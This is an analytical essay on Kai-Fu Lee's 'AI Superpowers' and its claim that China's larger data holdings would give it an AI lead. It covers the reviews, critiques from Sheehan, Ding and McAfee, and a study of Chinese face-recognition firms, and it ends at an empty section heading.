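# Kai-Fu Lee's "AI Superpowers" and China's data advantage: how the argument was received and how it has held up

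## What Lee argued in 2018 and how the book was received

*AI Superpowers* (2018) is a book by the computer scientist and venture capitalist Kai-Fu Lee about the artificial intelligence (AI) industries of China and the United States. Lee argued that China would soon match or overtake the United States, contrary to a common view that it could not rival Silicon Valley's ability to attract the best minds and let them think freely. His argument relied most on data. Chinese internet firms had more users than American ones and recorded more of what each user did, and Lee expected this data to give them better AI. This data-advantage thesis is separate from his forecast, because China could catch up for reasons that have little to do with data, or have more data than the United States and still stay behind.

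Lee was born in Taiwan, took a doctorate in AI at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1980s, and held senior posts at Apple, Microsoft and Google, where he ran the China business until 2009. He then founded Sinovation Ventures, a venture capital firm. In an October 2018 talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, *The Artificial Intelligence Race and the New World Order*, he said that the firm invested "basically" only in China and that AI was its largest area of investment. His companies therefore stood to gain if investors and customers believed his thesis. Sinovation's website made a similar case, listing China's roughly 800 million internet users among the country's strengths in AI. Lee's career also gave him a close view of Chinese technology firms that few of his critics had.

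### Deep learning as Lee described it

Lee's argument rests on a particular view of deep learning, the method behind most of the AI of 2018. A deep-learning system is a neural network, which uses many layers of adjustable numbers to turn an input into an output. Engineers give it a measurable goal and many past examples. The training procedure repeatedly compares the network's output on each example with the known result and adjusts the numbers to reduce the error.

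At the Council on Foreign Relations, Lee explained this with an example from lending. A company his firm had funded made an app that used data from an applicant's phone to decide on a loan in about two seconds, with the goal of keeping the default rate low. With the shallow networks Lee had studied as a student, a person had to choose the facts that mattered, such as income. A network with many layers can take in all the data, including the phone's battery level, and training determines which facts help predict repayment. Battery level turns out to help slightly. Each new batch of loans then lowers the default rate a little more.

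Lee stressed that each AI system learns only a single task, and only from a huge amount of data. He said similar ideas existed when he wrote his thesis, but there was too little data to make them work. In his account, the internet supplied that data, because each click on a search result or a product gave a system another example to learn from. The data-advantage argument follows from this view of AI. If the view is right, whoever holds the records of an activity has a large advantage in automating it, and a rival with cleverer researchers but no records has little to train on.

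### The four premises

The book's case for China comes down to four premises.

1. Recent progress in AI applies one breakthrough, and no comparable one is in sight. Lee counted deep learning as the only real breakthrough in the field's sixty-two years. He concluded that an "age of discovery" had given way to an "age of implementation", in which the main work is applying known methods to one problem after another.
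2. Once computing power and engineering talent pass a certain threshold, the quantity of data decides how good a system is. A passage in the book describes this as a move from an age of expertise to an age of data: an average engineer with far more data can beat the world's leading experts.
3. China has far more data. Lee's slogan for this was "If data is the new oil, then China is the new Saudi Arabia." He distinguished the breadth of the data (how many users a firm has data on) from its depth (how many kinds of behaviour it records for each), and put China ahead on both.
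4. Chinese entrepreneurs and engineers turn data into products faster, with support from the state. Lee described founders hardened by brutal competition at home, a very large supply of competent engineers, and a government whose endorsement of AI made local officials and banks readier to spend on it.

Lee concluded from these that China would "soon match or even overtake" the United States in developing and deploying AI. He was more careful in an excerpt that the Asia Society published, where he called the skilful application of AI China's greatest opportunity to catch up with the United States and "possibly surpass" it.

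In the same excerpt, Lee describes how the effort began. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's British subsidiary DeepMind, beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one at the board game Go, and more than 280 million people in China watched. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie of China, then the world's best player. Lee called this China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite whose 1957 launch set off the American space programme. Less than two months after Ke's defeat, the Chinese government published a plan to make China the world's centre of AI innovation by 2030. By Lee's figures, Chinese investors supplied 48% of the world's venture funding for AI in 2017, surpassing American investors for the first time.

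Lee put a number on the third premise at the Council on Foreign Relations. He supposed that China has three to four times as many users and that its data on each user is three to four times as deep. Multiplied together, these give nine to sixteen times as much data, which he rounded to ten. He cited no measurement for either factor, so the figure is best read as an illustration. He then said that a Chinese company "with equivalent skillset and funding" would probably collect ten times more data and therefore build better AI. This comparison assumes that the two firms are alike in everything except their data.

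Lee also acknowledged that his premise that no "deep learning 2.0" was coming "may very well be wrong", and said the United States would probably lead in any such technology. He estimated that Americans outnumbered Chinese ten to one among the thousand or so best researchers. China had the advantage in numbers only among the larger pool of a hundred thousand or a million engineers who could apply a known method. He described these engineers as equipped to build AI products but not to "disrupt" AI. He thought another breakthrough was possible within ten years but would not say how likely it was.

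This concession affects more than one of Lee's premises. Data can decide the contest only while everyone uses roughly the same method, and a large supply of competent engineers is most valuable when they have a settled method to apply. A new breakthrough would make research matter again, and Lee thought the United States was well ahead in research. His forecast for China therefore depended on there being no such breakthrough, a prediction he held with much less confidence than the book's tone suggests.

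### The reviews

Many reviewers recommended the book, but those who examined its forecasts mostly doubted them. *How China's Rise as AI Superpower Could Reshape the World* (2018), by Clay Chandler, *Fortune*'s executive editor for Asia, was among the warmest reviews. It called the book well worth reading in full and put its thesis more sharply, saying that China would overtake the United States "within a decade". Martin Wolf, the chief economics commentator of the *Financial Times*, met Lee at a conference in China in March 2019 and wrote a sympathetic column about the book that April, *China Battles the US in the Artificial Intelligence Arms Race*. US Senator Mark Warner recommended the book in *Politico*'s 2018 reading list. *Finding humanity in the great power competition for artificial intelligence* (2019), a review in the legal journal *Judicature*, says that Justice Anthony Kennedy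 of the US Supreme Court had recommended the book to the reviewer.

This praise shows that the book reached a wide audience, but it is weak evidence that Lee was right. Chandler and Wolf mostly restate his case, and neither tests his claim about data. Wolf raises a worry in his last line, but it is about AI itself.

*The gladiator's edge* (2018), the review in *The Economist*, had a headline saying that China would prevail, but its answer to whether Lee is right was "For the most part, probably not." The reviewer found Lee largely persuasive on data, capital and regulation but rejected his conclusion, arguing that three decades of Chinese capitalism were too few to show that a no-holds-barred economy beats one with rules. The review also grouped the book with business scare stories such as Ezra Vogel's *Japan as Number One*. At the end of the year, the magazine called the book "thought-provoking,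 if not altogether convincing", a verdict that the book's own website quotes among the praise.

Robert Atkinson, an economist who heads the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, reviewed the book for the *New York Journal of Books*. He found the first half, on AI and the competing firms, "extremely accessible and informative", but thought Lee was too kind to Chinese companies that had stolen American intellectual property and said too little about subsidies. He also doubted that more data always helps as much as Lee supposed. He still drew on Lee's thesis to argue that the United States should not follow Europe in restricting the data that companies can collect.

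Atkinson disagreed with the second half of the book, on jobs. Lee predicted that AI would be able to do 40 to 50 percent of American jobs within fifteen to twenty years, and that unemployment would reach 20 to 25 percent. Atkinson replied that most serious studies put the share of jobs at 10 to 25 percent and unemployment below 8 percent. His main objection was that Lee treats the amount of work in an economy as fixed. When a company automates a job, he argued, the savings go into lower prices or higher wages, and people spend the money on other things that someone has to make.

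Preston McAfee, another economist, doubted the job forecasts for a different reason. He had been chief economist at Yahoo, a research director at Google, and then chief economist at Microsoft, and he disclosed that he also advised the Luohan Academy, a research institute created by the Chinese company Alibaba. In *Review of AI Superpowers*, he argued that the important question is whether a technology raises or lowers the skill workers need. A bulldozer replaces hundreds of people who dig with shovels but needs a driver who knows more than they did, while a cotton gin needs someone who knows less. Since Lee himself described AI as narrow, and general intelligence as possibly centuries away, McAfee expected AI to be a tool for experts more than a replacement for them.

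McAfee still "strongly" recommended the book, but he criticized its evidence. He wrote that Lee defends his propositions mainly with anecdotes, and found it "a delicious irony" that someone who emphasizes data so much should offer forecasts without any to support them. The criticism is fair when applied to the tenfold estimate, but less so for the account of Chinese companies, where Lee was reporting on an industry he had worked in for twenty years.

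The most detailed response was *Beyond The AI Arms Race*, published in *Foreign Affairs* in November 2018 by three AI policy researchers, Remco Zwetsloot, Helen Toner and Jeffrey Ding. Ding had written *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, a study of the Chinese government's AI strategy, at Oxford. *Beyond The AI Arms Race* called the book's chapters on China's technology sector excellent, along with those on jobs and inequality, which Atkinson had told Lee to leave to economists. The three researchers thought the middle of the book, which presents the thesis about China and the United States, left "the most to be desired".

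They accepted the third premise, calling it "indisputable" that China has much more data, but objected to the others. They denied that deep learning was a single finished breakthrough, questioned how much data matters and how well Chinese firms could use theirs, and thought Lee too trusting of state-funded projects. They acknowledged that he was not wholly one-sided, since he said American firms had a clear lead in business applications and self-driving cars. But they thought he overrated China because he was so keen to correct people who underrated it.

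### The arms-race objection

Zwetsloot and colleagues also thought the overstatement could do harm. A government that believes it is losing a race may deploy weapons before they are safe or let dangerous technology spread, and a book that exaggerates China's lead makes that belief more likely. They reported that a Google search for "AI arms race" found fewer than 300 results from before 2016 and more than 50,000 by the time they wrote. The increase is little evidence of Lee's own influence, because much of this talk came before his book. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google's parent company, had warned in 2017 that China would catch up by 2020 and be ahead by 2025.

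In his last chapter, "Our Global AI Story", Lee himself warned that talk of a race encourages zero-sum thinking, and he asked readers to compare AI with the early export of steam engines and lightbulbs. Zwetsloot and colleagues judged this "too little, too late" in a book with such a title, and they cited the headline in *The Economist* as a sign of what readers had taken from it.

He gave his reasons more fully in an interview with the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations a week after publication. American investors fund American companies that build products for developed countries, he said, while Chinese investors fund Chinese companies that build for Chinese users, so one side's growth does not shrink the other's. This argument works for the two home markets but less well for the rest of the world, where the book itself has the two countries dividing up customers, and readers could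 reasonably take him to be describing a contest. Chandler quotes Lee's view that Chinese firms would have "a better shot" at Southeast Asia, Africa and the Middle East. The think tank CNAS (2023) recalled his remark that some countries might have "no choice but to become a vassal state" of one power or the other.

Batson (2018), in *Seizing the moment for artificial intelligence*, agreed with Lee that AI had entered a phase that played to China's strengths and expected China to do well, but held that it made no sense to call this a race. Others repeated the alarm and left out Lee's caution. An essay from Harvard's Belfer Center set out to "sound an alarm" over the prospect that China would overtake the United States in applying AI within a decade. The race metaphor was still being debated in June 2026, when researchers at Cambridge published an anthology, the Bennett School of Public Policy's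 *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), to dispute the idea that AI is a zero-sum race between two superpowers.

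## Did China have more data, and was it useful?

Zwetsloot and colleagues disputed most of Lee's case but accepted his premise about data. They noted that China had more internet users than the United States and Europe combined, and that these users relied on apps such as WeChat for everything from doctors' appointments to taxes. Matt Sheehan, an analyst of Chinese technology, thought this conceded too much. In *Much Ado About Data*, a 2019 report from MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's think tank in Chicago, he argued that no single total can measure how useful data is for AI. He compared data to labour, where the quality and mobility of workers matter to an economy as much as their number.

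### Sheehan's five dimensions

Sheehan compared the two countries on quantity, depth, quality, diversity and access. His "quantity" is close to what Lee called breadth, and he thought China's population was a misleading measure of it. An AI system learns from a firm's users wherever they live, and the big American firms have most of their users abroad. WeChat, Tencent's messaging and payments app, had 1.1 billion users, few of them outside China, while Facebook had 2.3 billion. Chinese firms could grow faster because of their huge home market, but American firms could eventually reach more users. Sheehan called quantity a tie, according to the South China Morning Post's *Think China's data is an unbeatable AI advantage?*

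Lee considered China's data deeper than America's. People in Chinese cities used their phones to rent bicycles, order meals and book appointments, which left records with companies such as Tencent, Alibaba and Meituan. American firms knew a great deal about what people searched for and liked online, but much less about what they did offline.

Sheehan thought the United States had better-quality data, for two reasons. First, American data tended to be more accurate. A Chinese agency that wanted to predict days of severe smog, he wrote, would train a system on past pollution readings, and the system would learn false patterns from false readings. He thought such inaccuracy was common in Chinese data sets, both public and private. Second, American hospitals, companies and government offices had started putting their records into consistent databases much earlier, and a system cannot learn from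 thousands of handwritten diagnoses. Lee partly agreed, crediting American companies with more standardized data practices.

The United States also had an advantage in the diversity of its data, because the users of Google and Facebook speak more languages and come from more ethnic groups than those of WeChat or Baidu. A face-recognition system trained on a billion Chinese faces may struggle in Ethiopia or Norway. Sheehan made an exception for income diversity, because Chinese firms had deep data on people ranging from the Shanghai elite to poor farmers in Guizhou, which might help them in other emerging markets.

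China had a clear lead in the last of the five, access, which covered data from public spaces. Its cities shared camera and traffic data with private firms such as Alibaba, and its police worked with face-recognition start-ups on a surveillance system that also tracked the Uyghur minority, while some American cities were banning face recognition. Sheehan warned, though, that many Chinese cameras did not use AI, and that even those that did often could not store their footage properly or combine it with other data.

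That makes two dimensions for each country and one tie, but the score means little in itself. Sheehan called his ratings "relatively subjective" and asked readers to suggest ways of measuring each dimension. How much each dimension matters also depends on the product. Diversity hardly matters to a firm that sells only in China, and a shopping site has no use for camera footage. One of his ratings is also out of date. He wrote that Chinese firms would gain in quantity and diversity if apps like TikTok kept growing abroad, and TikTok has since passed a billion users.

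### The tenfold estimate

Lee reached his tenfold estimate by assuming that China had three to four times as many users as the US and three to four times as much data on each. The user ratio is a little high but reasonable for the two home markets, since China's 800 million internet users were about two and a half times the US population. Counting foreign users reverses the advantage, because WeChat's 1.1 billion users were just under half of Facebook's 2.3 billion. If WeChat had three to four times as much data on each user, as Lee assumed, it would have 1.4 to 1.9 times as much data as Facebook in total. To have ten times as much, it would need about 21 times as much on each user.

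This is only a rough check on one pair of companies, and it could be wrong in either direction. Lee's depth factor compares Chinese users with Americans, and Sheehan noted that American firms often know less about their users abroad, so the gap between Chinese users and Facebook's average user may be wider. But WeChat's user count exceeded the number of people online in China, presumably because some people hold several accounts, so the actual number of users was probably lower.

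The evidence for the depth factor is thin. Lee told CBS News that people in China ordered takeaway food 10 times more than in the United States, made mobile payments 50 times more and used shared bicycles 300 times more. These appear to be national totals, which already include China's larger population, so multiplying them by the number of users would count that population twice. Per person, the ratios would be roughly 2.4, 12 and 70, which are too far apart for a single factor to represent.

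Another problem with the payments figure is that it counts only payments by phone. McAfee pointed out that phone payments spread so quickly in China because many people there could not get a credit card. Americans paid by card, and card companies keep records too. He put the scale of Visa's transactions close to WeChat Pay's and judged China's advantage in financial data "modest or non-existent". He added that Tencent and Alibaba held most of the Chinese records, which limited the records' value to anyone else.

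Lee saw the same comparison very differently, saying in remarks published by the China-Britain Business Council that Tencent and Alibaba had "probably ten times more data" than Visa or Mastercard. Neither he nor McAfee gave a source. If McAfee is right about the number of transactions, Lee's claim can be true only if Alibaba's payment system is many times larger than Tencent's, or if each Chinese record contains much more than a card record does. The second is possible in principle, since Tencent could link a payment to whatever else the same person does in its apps. But Zwetsloot and colleagues cite company insiders who said that bureaucratic and technical obstacles made it hard to combine the data that Tencent's departments collected.

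Lee's claim about depth is therefore partly right. Chinese firms recorded more of their users' daily lives, but nobody had measured how much more, and a firm gains from this only if it can combine the records.

Samm Sacks, a specialist in China's digital economy at the think tank New America, told the South China Morning Post that the "myth" of a Chinese data advantage was strengthening arguments against privacy laws in the United States. Atkinson had used Lee's thesis in much this way in his review.

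### Data for one task and another

Comparisons of national totals also assume that data is useful for AI in general. Ding called this a myth in *Forward Thinking on China and artificial intelligence with Jeffrey Ding*, a McKinsey Global Institute podcast interview, and said that data is "always application-specific". Having the most mobile phone users does not help a country build self-driving cars. The *Foreign Affairs* review, which Ding co-wrote, made the same objection to Lee's comparison of data with oil, on the grounds that a data set mostly helps to answer questions about the thing it records.

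Lee cannot easily reject this objection, because it follows from his own view that each AI system learns only a single task. If so, a company automating lending needs loan records, and another company's billion bicycle trips are of little use to it. The fair comparison is between the data that Chinese and American firms have for the same product. The same applies to newer versions of the argument, such as Staheli's argument in *Chinese Data Strategy and Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) about sensor readings from Chinese factories.

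This comparison does favour China for some products. Zwetsloot and colleagues accepted that foreign firms would struggle to match Chinese ones at predicting which news stories Chinese readers want, or at recognizing faces in street footage. They doubted that such narrow advantages would have the large geopolitical effects the book suggests. They also cited Andrew Ng, a leading AI researcher, who called big data "overhyped" because many problems never produce enough data to train a system. In those cases, a large population gives a firm no advantage.

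The view of data as a general resource is weakest for military AI. *Messier than Oil*, a study from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that comparing how much raw data two countries produce is too simple, and that the advantage goes to whichever country first has data ready for a given application. Someone has to store the data digitally, clean it, label it and prepare it for training, and the country that finishes this work first can start experimenting sooner. China's access to commercial data is likely to bring little military advantage, according to the study, because military systems need data from the settings in which they will operate.

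*The Geopolitics of Data*, the education company DeepLearning.AI's summary of the study, gives the example of a self-driving tank that has to cross ground full of shell holes. Data from civilian cars in traffic would not help it. The Chinese government can requisition commercial data in a way that the American government cannot, but this power is much less useful if most of the data is the wrong kind. The study found that no country had a clear advantage in military AI.

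Chinese data may also be less useful when a Chinese company sells abroad. Lee argued that American internet firms failed in China partly because the Chinese market is unusual. McAfee replied that if the market is so unusual that only Chinese companies can succeed there, data from it is likely to be "next to useless" elsewhere. Sheehan's point about emerging markets partly answers this, since a farmer in Guizhou may shop more like a farmer in Indonesia than like an American. Both arguments are plausible, but neither McAfee nor Sheehan tested his.

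McAfee also questioned whether data explained the success of the Chinese platforms that Lee admired. Lee thought companies that ran their own deliveries gained from the data this produced, but McAfee thought most of the value came from creating a market. Diners and restaurants each go to the app that already has the other, which makes it hard for a rival to break in. This would be true even if a delivery company deleted its records every night, so the success of such companies is weak evidence that data gave them better AI.

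### How quickly data loses its value

McAfee did agree with Lee about one important product, web search. People are always searching for new things, such as a song that came out this morning, and no search engine has old data on them. The company that receives the most searches finds out first what people mean, so more data gives it a better product.

This led him to distinguish kinds of data by how quickly they lose value. A photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge that someone labelled fifty years ago is nearly as useful for training as one labelled today. Someone who searched for ski resorts last year is probably still interested in skiing, but someone who searched for a pickup truck has probably bought one. McAfee put the half-life of news data at less than a day. A company can build up labelled photographs over many years and catch up with a rival that started earlier. In search, news and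 much of advertising, old records are worth little, so a company needs a large flow of new ones. McAfee thought a shortage of data was less likely to hold a company back in classifying photographs or handling customer complaints.

China's many active users gave its companies this kind of data flow. But the products that depend on it most are also among the most local. A company can learn very little from this morning's clicks in Chengdu about what readers in São Paulo will want this afternoon. The flow made Chinese search and news apps better for Chinese users, in a market where Google's search engine and Facebook were absent anyway.

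For some tasks, engineers can also generate data instead of collecting it. Sheehan mentioned AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go entirely by playing against itself, and Ding believed that Waymo, Google's self-driving car sister company, had driven more miles in simulation than on roads. Both thought such methods could make large collections of real data less important. The methods work best where engineers can write down the rules of a game or the physics of driving. Nobody has comparable rules for what people will want to buy, so records of consumer behaviour are harder to replace.

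### Police data and face recognition

The best evidence for Lee comes from face recognition, where Chinese firms had data that closely matched the task. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) studied Chinese face-recognition firms after they won contracts from the police and other public security agencies. Firms with these contracts process footage from street cameras, and the economists examined whether this access helped them make products for private customers, such as a system that follows shoppers through a store.

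The researchers identified 7,837 face-recognition firms and matched them with almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They could not see how much data each firm received, so they estimated it from the number of high-resolution cameras per person that the local authorities had already bought. A dense network films the same face several times, which makes the footage better for training. They called a contract data-rich if it came from an area above the median on this measure, and data-scarce if the area was below it. To measure innovation, they counted the software products each firm registered with the government.

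Simply comparing firms that had contracts with firms that had none would have misled them, because stronger firms win more contracts. They therefore looked at firms whose first contract came from a security agency, and asked whether output rose more after a data-rich contract than after a data-scarce one. Their model was

$$y_{it} = \sum_T \beta_{1T}\,T_{it}\,\mathrm{Data}_i + \sum_T \beta_{2T}\,T_{it} + \alpha_t + \gamma_i + \varepsilon_{it}$$

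Here $y_{it}$ is the number of commercial products that firm $i$ has released by half-year $t$. $T_{it}$ marks the number of half-years before or after the firm's first contract, and $\mathrm{Data}_i$ is 1 if that contract was data-rich and 0 if not. $\gamma_i$ removes fixed differences between firms, $\alpha_t$ removes changes that affected all firms at once, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the error. The coefficients $\beta_{2T}$ measure output before and after a data-scarce contract, and $\beta_{1T}$ measure the extra output that comes with a data-rich one.

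After one year, firms with data-rich contracts had released an estimated 1.0 more commercial products than they would have without the extra data. After three years the difference was about 1.9 products, or 20.2% of the level before the contract. The standard error is 0.55, so the effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.8 to 2.9 products. Output of government software also rose, by 2.9 products, or 51.9%. Both kinds of output rose even though government work could have drawn engineers away from commercial products. In Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes' AI Innovation Advantage* (2022), Yang suggested that this was because a firm can use the same algorithm for both, though he called this speculation.

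Data-rich contracts tended to go to older and better-funded firms, which might have grown faster in any case. But Beraja and colleagues found no difference between the two groups' output trends before the contracts. Their estimate also barely changed when they controlled for each firm's age, funding and earlier output, or for the contract's value, the work it specified and the wealth of the area. The software that sorted products by type of customer had a median accuracy of only 72%, although stricter sorting gave similar results. Another limitation is that a count of products does not measure how well they recognized faces.

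Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, a working paper of the European Corporate Governance Institute, drew on government contracts to challenge the idea that these firms could use the data at all. One contract, between the face-recognition firm Yitu and a railway police bureau, required Yitu to return all data, delete it from its own systems, and hand over the source code it had written for the project without keeping a copy. A cloud services contract between Huawei and the Sichuan provincial government had similar terms on data, with a penalty of 30% of the contract's value. Cheng and Lim suggested that firms innovated after winning contracts because they had government money and had to adapt their products to what an agency wanted. For training, firms could use public data, their own data or artificial images of faces.

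This explanation accounts for a general rise in output after government contracts. It does not easily explain why output rose more where there were more cameras, since Beraja and colleagues had controlled for the money and the work specified. Police with many cameras may still have asked for more demanding work that the contract text did not reveal. The contracts are also limited evidence. Cheng and Lim describe two in detail, one of them unrelated to face recognition, while Beraja and colleagues counted 28,023 that involved a face-recognition firm. Firms may also have ignored a ban on keeping data, and Cheng and Lim do not rule out informal sharing. A founder of a leading Chinese AI firm said in 2019 that "Government data are the biggest source of data for AI firms like us."

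The effect on output is therefore better established than how it came about. The effect is also a difference between Chinese firms, so it cannot show how any of them compared with an American rival. Only a narrow form of Lee's claim survives. A firm with more data from the activity it wants to automate can use that data to make more products, and probably better ones where the data goes out of date quickly, as long as its customers resemble the people in the data. Chinese firms had this advantage in recognizing faces on Chinese streets and in choosing news for Chinese readers.

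## Would implementation and entrepreneurs matter more than research?

Lee's forecast depended on China's data advantage, but it also assumed that most of the necessary research had already been done and that Chinese entrepreneurs would turn the results into products faster than American ones.

In this argument, discovery means inventing a new method, such as a better way to train a neural network. Implementation means turning a known method into a working product, such as a lending app. Diffusion is the spread of such products through the economy, to farms, clinics and factories that have little to do with technology. Lee's "age of implementation" treats implementation and diffusion as one. In *The Four Waves of A.I*, an essay adapted from the book, Lee (2018) compared the period to the one in which people learned to use electricity for lighting, cooking and trains.

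A country can be good at implementation and still poor at diffusion. Suppose it has 2,000 world-class AI start-ups and each sells to 100 businesses. Even if no two start-ups share a customer, they reach only 200,000 businesses, or 1% of an economy with 20 million. Lee's evidence came mostly from start-ups and internet companies, so it is much stronger on implementation than on diffusion.

### Was the research finished?

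Lee dated the one breakthrough to a 2006 paper by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and thought nothing since had matched it. Zwetsloot and colleagues replied that the ideas behind deep learning were decades old. In their account, progress had come from a series of small and medium-sized innovations, helped by faster hardware and larger data sets, and these innovations were still coming. Laboratories doing fundamental research would therefore keep making discoveries that entrepreneurs seeking quick profits would not.

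Image recognition is a good test, because it was the showpiece of deep learning before language models. Lee's essay mentions networks "thousands of layers deep", but for years after 2006 engineers could not train anything like that. Past a certain depth, extra layers made a network worse. In 2015 four researchers at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing got round this by having each block of layers compute a correction to its input instead of a whole new output:

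$$y = x + F(x)$$

Here $x$ is what enters the block, $F(x)$ is the correction and $y$ is what leaves it. If a block has no useful correction to make, it can set $F(x)$ to zero and pass $x$ along unchanged, so extra depth does much less harm. The researchers trained a 152-layer network and won that year's best-known image-recognition contest. This supports Zwetsloot and colleagues, since the method that Lee treated as settled had changed a great deal only three years before his book. It also fits poorly with his view of Chinese engineers as people who apply AI without changing it, especially as he had founded the laboratory where the researchers worked.

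But Lee had a good answer, which was that research is open. *A tale of two tech giants* (Xing, 2018) reports that he told an audience in Shanghai that the United States led in fundamental AI research "by at least 10 years", but that this gave it little advantage because academics publish their work. Lee's book adds that AI experiments are easy to repeat and that researchers publish quickly for fear of being overtaken. The Beijing team did publish, and engineers everywhere copied the design.

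So Lee's argument holds as long as new discoveries reach Chinese companies soon after someone makes them. This is a weaker claim than saying discovery has ended, and easier to defend. The argument fails if companies stop publishing. Lee saw this, and named a breakthrough inside a "hermetically sealed corporate environment" outside China as the biggest threat to China's position. By his count, Google then employed more than half of the top hundred AI researchers.

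Chinese researchers have since done better than Lee's ten-to-one estimate for the best researchers would suggest. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) puts China's share of AI publications at nearly 36% in 2025, up from less than 5% in 2000, with more citations per paper than the United States. The study does not test whether publications lead to better technology. The United States still leads among the hundred most-cited AI papers, with 50 to China's 34, according to *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025). But the kind of research Lee thought China could do without may have contributed to any gains China has made in AI.

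### Copying, fraud and "going heavy"

Lee's model entrepreneur was Wang Xing, who copied the American social network Friendster in 2003, Facebook in 2005, Twitter in 2007 and the discount site Groupon in 2010. Hundreds of other Chinese companies copied Groupon. When anyone can copy an app, a founder has to win by working harder, spending more or building something that rivals cannot easily copy. Wang's company, Meituan, won partly by recruiting and managing its own delivery riders.

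Lee used "going heavy" to describe Chinese internet companies spending money to run more of their business themselves. The review site Dianping, which later merged with Meituan, moved into payments and delivery, while its American counterpart Yelp tried delivery and then went back to reviews. Tujia manages many of the homes it lets, unlike Airbnb, and the taxi app Didi bought petrol stations. Zwetsloot and colleagues explain that weak intellectual property protection made this spending necessary. Lee thought stronger protection, and a distaste for copying, let Silicon Valley companies "coast on the basis of one original idea or lucky break".

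McAfee agreed with Lee that copying is a normal stage of development, and pointed to Japanese cars and cameras, which people once ridiculed. He disagreed about going heavy, because labour is much cheaper in China. Paying people to deliver meals or queue at a hospital can make sense in Beijing but lose money in Los Angeles. If he is right, American companies that stayed "light" were responding sensibly to American wages, and Lee was wrong to see this as complacency.

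McAfee was harsher about the fraud and "dirty tricks" that Lee describes with some admiration. He argued that a company that cheats its way to success will go on cheating, and that the likely result is another Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal in 2001. He also thought weak courts would make foreign customers wary of Chinese AI. His warning is plausible for particular companies, but he offers no evidence that fraud was more common among the firms that survived. Competition may also have removed some of the worst offenders.

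McAfee's best argument was about foreign markets. Lee held that American internet companies failed in China because local rivals were better, and he played down protectionism. McAfee replied that Google, Facebook, eBay and Uber had done well nearly everywhere else. If Chinese competition really produced stronger companies, he argued, they should have been flourishing in countries "like Indonesia, Iceland or Egypt", and mostly they were not. Huawei and Xiaomi sold phones around the world, but he attributed that to their hardware.

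ByteDance built TikTok on its experience of recommending news and videos in China, and the app became the most downloaded in the world. The shopping app Temu, from the owner of the Chinese retailer Pinduoduo, followed in 2022. By McAfee's test, Lee's argument now looks stronger, at least for consumer apps. TikTok supports his claim about entrepreneurs more than his claim about data, because the advantage ByteDance could take abroad was mainly its skill at building a recommendation system and improving it quickly, rather than its Chinese viewing records. But two or three successes do not prove that a whole business culture is superior, and Chinese companies still cannot be compared with Google and Facebook inside China, where both remain blocked.

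The other part of Lee's fourth premise was state support. According to the book, a government call for "mass entrepreneurship and innovation" led to 6,600 new start-up incubators, quadrupling the total. Zwetsloot and colleagues thought such programmes usually delivered less than they promised. A $150 billion Chinese semiconductor fund, which other analysts had cited as evidence of the country's strength, had invested only $12 billion since 2014. The number of incubators is also poor evidence of good companies, because incubators are easy to open.

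### How many engineers?

Jeffrey Ding's figures contradicted Lee's belief that China had more competent engineers. In 2019 Ding told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, that China had 39,200 AI practitioners and the United States had 78,700, about twice as many. The combined total of about 118,000 is within the range (a hundred thousand to a million) where Lee expected China to be ahead.

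The count is not very solid. The same two numbers appear in a 2017 report by Tencent's research institute, which added up the staff of 592 Chinese and 1,078 American AI companies. That method leaves out engineers who work on AI at banks or carmakers. CSET found estimates of the world's AI workforce ranging from 22,000 people to more than 700,000, depending on whether people needed a doctorate or just some skill in machine learning to be counted, and judged that no credible estimate existed for China. Lee's claim about engineers therefore has little evidence behind it. The best-known count contradicts it, but nobody has measured what he was describing.

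### Ding's implementation gap

Ding had objected in *Foreign Affairs* that research was unfinished, and he later made a broader case against Lee's optimism. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding (2024) argued that people pay too much attention to research and that China's real weakness is in diffusion, as defined above. His "implementation gap" is the distance between producing new AI and getting most of the economy to use it.

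Ding's argument starts from the idea of a general-purpose technology, which economists define as one that keeps improving, finds uses in many industries, and raises output only when those industries make changes of their own. Electric motors, for instance, raised output once owners had reorganized their factories around them. Ding argues that the United States rose between 1870 and 1914 because it adapted machine tools across almost every branch of industry, and that its record of invention in electricity and chemicals mattered less. If AI is this kind of technology, a country's strength in it should be measured by how widely its industries adapt it, rather than by its number of leading start-ups or top papers.

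His evidence about China comes mainly from earlier information technologies:

- China ranked 83rd in a United Nations agency's index of access to and use of information technology, 67 places behind the United States.
- More than 85% of American firms used cloud computing in 2018, over twice the Chinese rate. Cloud services matter because most firms will rent AI and not run it themselves.
- Fewer than a tenth of small and medium-sized Chinese firms had begun projects that use data to make predictions, according to a 2020 report.

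Ding also gives reasons for the gap. Censorship and rules on storing data inside China cut small firms off from foreign cloud services, and large state-owned companies were nervous about putting their data in any cloud. Chinese universities and companies wrote fewer than half as many joint AI papers as American ones. Ding regards the fast spread of mobile payments and high-speed rail as an exception. Lee's best examples of Chinese success, consumer apps from a few giant companies, are similar exceptions, so Ding can accept nearly all of them and still reject Lee's conclusion.

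He found a newer example in language models. Chinese laboratories released more than 100 of them in the first half of 2023, but the Chinese technology outlet Leiphone reported an "impassable chasm" between the technology and its use. Many companies did not really use the models, which did poorly on specialized industrial tasks and cost a lot to adapt. This situation closely resembles that of the imaginary country with 2,000 start-ups.

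The weak point is that most of the figures date from 2020 or earlier. A firm that was slow to rent servers in 2018 may not be slow to use a chatbot that its staff already have on their phones. Slow adoption is also not unique to China. Ding cites a 2024 survey in which only 7% of Americans used ChatGPT every day, though the survey did not cover China. He shows convincingly that China had been behind in comparable technologies, but when he wrote, he could only forecast that it would also be behind in AI.

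### Adoption in 2025 and 2026

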